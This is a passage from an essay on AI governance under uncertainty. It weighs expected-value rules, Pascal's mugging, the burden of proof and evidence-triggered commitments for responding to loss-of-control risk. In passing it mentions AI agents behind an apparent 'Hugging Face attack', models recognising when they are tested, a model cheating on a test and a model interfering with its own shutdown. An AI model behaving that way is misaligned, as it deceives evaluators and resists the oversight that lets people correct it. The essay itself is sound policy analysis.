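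The investigation didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. These are the questions that matter most for loss of control. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents, which would help answer the last question. For now they can't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI says its own researchers have no access to it either.

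## How much evidence is enough to act

Any government that wants to respond to the Hugging Face attack has to decide what to do while the most important questions about it are still open. How much evidence you need before you act depends on what you stand to lose if you are wrong. For example, you probably insure your home even though you don't believe it will burn down.

### Drugs and belt buckles

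The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this is true of science as well. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone testing a sample of a drug for a poison should want to be much surer of the result than someone testing a sample of belt buckles for defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

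In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, about the risk that the first atomic explosion would start an uncontrollable chain reaction. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the physics, later insisted that the disaster had been impossible.

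Many people think scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended this view with the example of a batch of polio vaccine. Live virus in a real polio vaccine had killed ten people the year before. If tests on a sample make it fairly probable that a batch is free of live virus, that may be good enough to give it to pet monkeys but not to children. A scientist who declares the batch safe has to guess what people will use it for. If she states the probability instead, the monkeys' owner and the children's doctor can each decide whether to use it.

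Rudner anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who says the probability is 95% has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 95%. This reply seems inadequate, because the scientist can revise a reported probability without ever having told anyone that the vaccine was safe. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

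Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful for AI. Hubinger's job may help him estimate the danger, but it gives him no special authority on how much medical progress or economic growth people should give up to reduce it.

### A rule for acting

The simplest rule for such decisions is to act if

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* is the share of that probability the measure would remove, *L* is the loss if the harm happens and *C* is the cost of the measure. The left side is the loss that the measure prevents on average.

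This example uses two hypothetical measures against a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. One might be a programme of inspections, and the other a long halt to training new models. The two probabilities are the median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 that superforecasters and AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament.

| | Cheap measure | Expensive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (*C*) | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
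| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | 10% | 50% |
| Worth doing if *p* is above | 0.1% | 2% |
| Average loss prevented if *p* is 0.38% | $38 billion | $190 billion |
| Average loss prevented if *p* is 3% | $300 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The superforecaster and the expert should both support the cheap measure, so they can fund it without spending another four months arguing about the risk. They still need to debate the risk before deciding on the expensive measure, which is a good investment at the expert's estimate of 3% but a bad one at the superforecaster's 0.38%.

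A sceptic needs much less evidence to support the expensive measure than to believe in the danger. The superforecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 260 to think extinction as likely as not, but a ratio of a little over 5 would raise her estimate above 2%. She could then support the halt while thinking there was a 98% chance that it would prove unnecessary.

People argue a lot about *p*, but the other three numbers are not much better known. If the inspections removed only 1% of the risk instead of 10%, they would be worth doing only if *p* were above 1%, and the two forecasters would disagree about them as well. A measure can also increase the risk, for example by leaving the field to less careful companies, in which case *r* is negative. The cost of a halt includes the benefits AI would have produced in the meantime, such as new medicines.

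The $100 trillion used for *L* is far too low for extinction. It is roughly what the world economy produces in a year, or about $12,000 for each person alive. American regulators value one life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, and the expensive measure would be worth doing even if the risk were only one in 40,000. The superforecaster's estimate is about 150 times that. So the disagreement in the table may come more from the value of *L* than from the forecasts.

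### Pascal's wallet

The rule becomes dangerous if anyone can make *L* as large as they like. In 2009 Bostrom told a story, based on an earlier example of Yudkowsky's, in which an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times its value the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying. But however low he puts the chance of being repaid, the mugger can raise the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

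In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that warnings about extinction work like Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God even if he probably doesn't exist, because the reward would be infinite. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever live, including simulated people. On that view, almost any probability would make AI risk everyone's top priority all the time. Even if we count only people alive today, a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify stopping AI development, so they think it is vital to recognize that the 1% didn't come from a sound method.

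One reply is that 0.38% and 3% are far higher than the probability that a mugger has magic powers. This answers the objection that the probabilities are tiny, but not the objection that they are baseless, since a made-up 3% is no better supported than a made-up 0.0001%.

It is also reasonable to act on a small chance of a large gain. Jeffrey noticed that Socrates defended the search for knowledge this way. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, the search is justified even if the chance of finding any is only 0.1%. For the same reason, oil companies drill wells that will probably be dry.

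Pascal's mistake is to consider only one possibility. The mugger might instead be testing him, and might reward him for keeping his wallet. Pascal has no evidence for either possibility, so he has no reason to pay. In the same way, AI might conceivably kill everyone, but a ban on AI might also conceivably leave people without the one technology that could have stopped a terrible disease. We can't decide whether to ban AI from these possibilities alone. Somebody who wants a ban has to give a reason to think that the first is more likely, or that the ban would reduce the first risk by more than it increases the second. Experiments on deception and incidents like the Hugging Face attack provide some evidence of this kind, though it is weak, whereas the mugger provides none.

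A government could also protect itself by limiting *L*, for example by counting only people who are alive now. The loss would still be enormous, but nobody could keep increasing it to strengthen their argument. This seems better than ignoring every probability below a cutoff such as one in a million, because a company could then split a real danger into a thousand separate routes, each just under the cutoff, and ignore them all.

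### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor have another objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the value of *L*. They think a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who impose a burdensome policy owe the public an explanation, and "a forecaster said 3%" isn't one unless the forecaster can explain the 3%. Their example is a ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The government would be asking the people and companies who benefit from these models to bear most of the burden for the sake of a speculative danger.

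Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in a footnote that people who want restrictions carry a heavier burden of evidence. Those people must justify their probabilities and answer the suspicion that these are too high, while people who give low estimates don't have to meet the same standard unless someone uses a low estimate to justify a restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions.

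This is a serious argument, and people who warn about AI too often ignore it. But a government that does nothing also leaves people exposed to a risk they didn't choose. If a company trains a system with a 3% chance of killing everyone, bystanders have no more say in that decision than users of open models would have in a ban. Reasonable people can reject both the 3% estimate and the claim that the risk is negligible.

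Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that forbidding something needs a stronger justification than allowing it, and most people would agree. A state may still forbid people to endanger others, even when no harm follows. Drunk driving is a crime, although most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. But governments know from crash records that drunk driving is dangerous, and they have no such records for superintelligence, so the example doesn't show that a state may restrict people because of a guess.

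One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI would increase it. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar test for particular uses of AI. If the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, an assessor should ask whether the same action would be justified under each. The cheap measure in the table is justified at any risk between 0.38% and 3%, but not at 0.01% unless the inspections also help with a more ordinary problem, such as fraud.

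The law already puts the burden of proof on different people in different industries. In most, a company can sell a product until somebody shows that it is dangerous. But since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Few people consider that rule illiberal, but Congress passed it only after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people in 1937.

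One version of the precautionary principle places the burden of proof on a technology's makers. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes it as asking the people who promote a technology for evidence that its benefits justify its spread. Governments agreed to a milder version at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

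The strict version can't settle the argument about AI by itself. If nobody may do anything that could cause a catastrophe until they have proved it safe, governments may not ban AI either, because the ban could cause a catastrophe. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a related rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome may be. Jeffrey called it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". The rule doesn't help when every option's worst outcome is extinction. The Rio version avoids these problems, but working out which measures are cost-effective still requires some idea of *p*, *r*, *L* and *C*.

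Uuk and colleagues use the precautionary principle to argue that "weakly plausible" evidence of loss of control should lead governments to pay for better tests, rather than dismiss the danger or panic. They also don't want regulators to demand the same standard of evidence for every risk, since some dangers are much harder to study than others. That is reasonable up to a point, but if regulators accept weaker evidence *because* a claim is hard to test, they will give an advantage to people who make untestable claims. Regulators can avoid this by accepting weaker evidence only for cheaper measures.

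### The evidence dilemma

AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may get stuck with ineffective or harmful rules, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is getting worse in one respect, because models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The report makes no policy recommendations.

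California faced the dilemma in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a large model if there was an unreasonable risk of it causing mass casualties or similar harm. Several members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation had to be based on evidence, and asked a group of experts for advice.

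Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that evidence of risk isn't limited to harm that has already happened. For example, they write, we can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. They want governments to use simulations, history and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. They don't know whether the people with the most extreme fears are right, but they say that failing to act would be extremely harmful if so.

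They also recommend concentrating on *marginal* risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. This distinction is useful for weapons, since a chatbot adds little risk if its instructions for making a poison are also on the first page of search results. It is less useful for loss of control, because search engines have never posed that risk, so all of it is marginal.

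They mainly propose policies that generate evidence. Companies would publish information about their safety practices, report incidents and let outside researchers test their models. The law would protect employees who speak up. The oil industry's history shows why such duties might matter. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty.

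To estimate what such evidence is worth, suppose an official thinks the risk in the table is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%. The average is 1.69%, so the expensive measure would prevent an average loss of $845 billion at a cost of $1 trillion, and she should reject it. If she could learn the right figure before deciding, there would be a 50% chance of it being 3%, in which case she would adopt the measure and gain $500 billion on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to $250 billion. Even a reporting duty that did nothing itself to make AI safer would be worth $2.5 billion if it had a 1% chance of settling the question in time.

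### Demands for evidence as a way to delay

Calls for more evidence can also be a way of avoiding a decision. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) presents three similar calls for caution before acting. They came from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", a climate change sceptic in 1990, and the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. A former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the company play down the risks of smoking, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

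The comparison with tobacco is a little unfair. By 1965 the US surgeon general had reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies' allies were asking for evidence that already existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will kill everyone, so asking for it may be a delaying tactic or a sensible request. Casper and colleagues also complain that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's arguments, but not to reject them.

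The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules quickly. Without a duty to document dangers, companies have an incentive not to write them down, because lawyers warn that the documents could be used against them in court.

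They list 15 duties and policies of this second kind, including registration of the largest models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and records of how to shut a system down. By their count, as of February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place, and Britain and America had one each.

Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering a few models by mistake "practically negligible". That is probably true of registration, but less obviously true of independent testing. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that European regulators may impose only measures that are suitable, necessary and balanced. A company could therefore argue that a regulator has demanded too much testing, and nobody has worked out in detail how much testing would be excessive.

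### Deciding in advance what would count

Another way to handle the dilemma is to agree now on what to do if a particular finding appears later. Many AI companies have published such commitments. Anthropic's policy in early 2025, for example, called for stronger safeguards on any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That May, Bommasani and colleagues report, the company added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Anthropic had taken on the burden of showing that the safeguards weren't needed, but if it couldn't show this, it only had to add them and didn't have to stop.

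These commitments can appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Suppose governments agree that if testers make a particular discovery, they will impose a halt costing $1 trillion. A sceptic thinks the discovery has only a 2% chance, so she expects the agreement to cost 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. If the discovery is five or six times more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one, she should want the halt once the discovery is made.

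It is hard to choose which finding should trigger a halt. If it is too mild, such as a model cheating on a test, governments would have had to call a halt years ago. If it is too extreme, it may come too late or not at all. Gupta and colleagues want stronger evidence for stronger claims, and people should likewise want stronger evidence for stronger responses. If a model interferes with its own shutdown, a company has a good reason to hold that model back whatever the cause. Before halting all development, governments would want to know that the cause lies in training methods companies share and that better instructions won't fix it.

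The table compares the positions on two measures. Where people haven't stated a standard for a measure, it applies their general principle.

| Position | Needed before a reporting duty | Needed before a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Important gaps in what the public knows | No stated standard, but the benefits should justify the costs and AI should add to existing risks |
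| Casper and colleagues | No evidence of a particular danger, since ignorance is the reason for the duty | Stronger evidence, but they don't say how much |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A reason to think the duty would help even if the risk of extinction is negligible | A probability that the government can justify to the people it restricts, which they think nobody has |
| Commitments triggered by a finding | None, since people need the reports to know whether the finding has appeared | The finding itself |

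By October 2026, several governments had enacted reporting duties. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties start when a company uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). In September 2025, California passed a narrower law than SB 1047, which took effect in January 2026. The new law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

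California's law also gives some legal force to companies' commitments to act on particular findings, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the companies choose which findings require a response and what that response will be, and they can change both if they explain why.

No government seems to have enacted a general halt to AI development, or a law that would stop development automatically after a specified finding. The closest is probably the European Commission's power to make a company withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, which doesn't stop the company from training another one. *Bounding the Black Box* points out that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, so even an official who was certain that the risk of extinction was 3%, or 0.38%, would find no threshold in those frameworks to compare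 it with.
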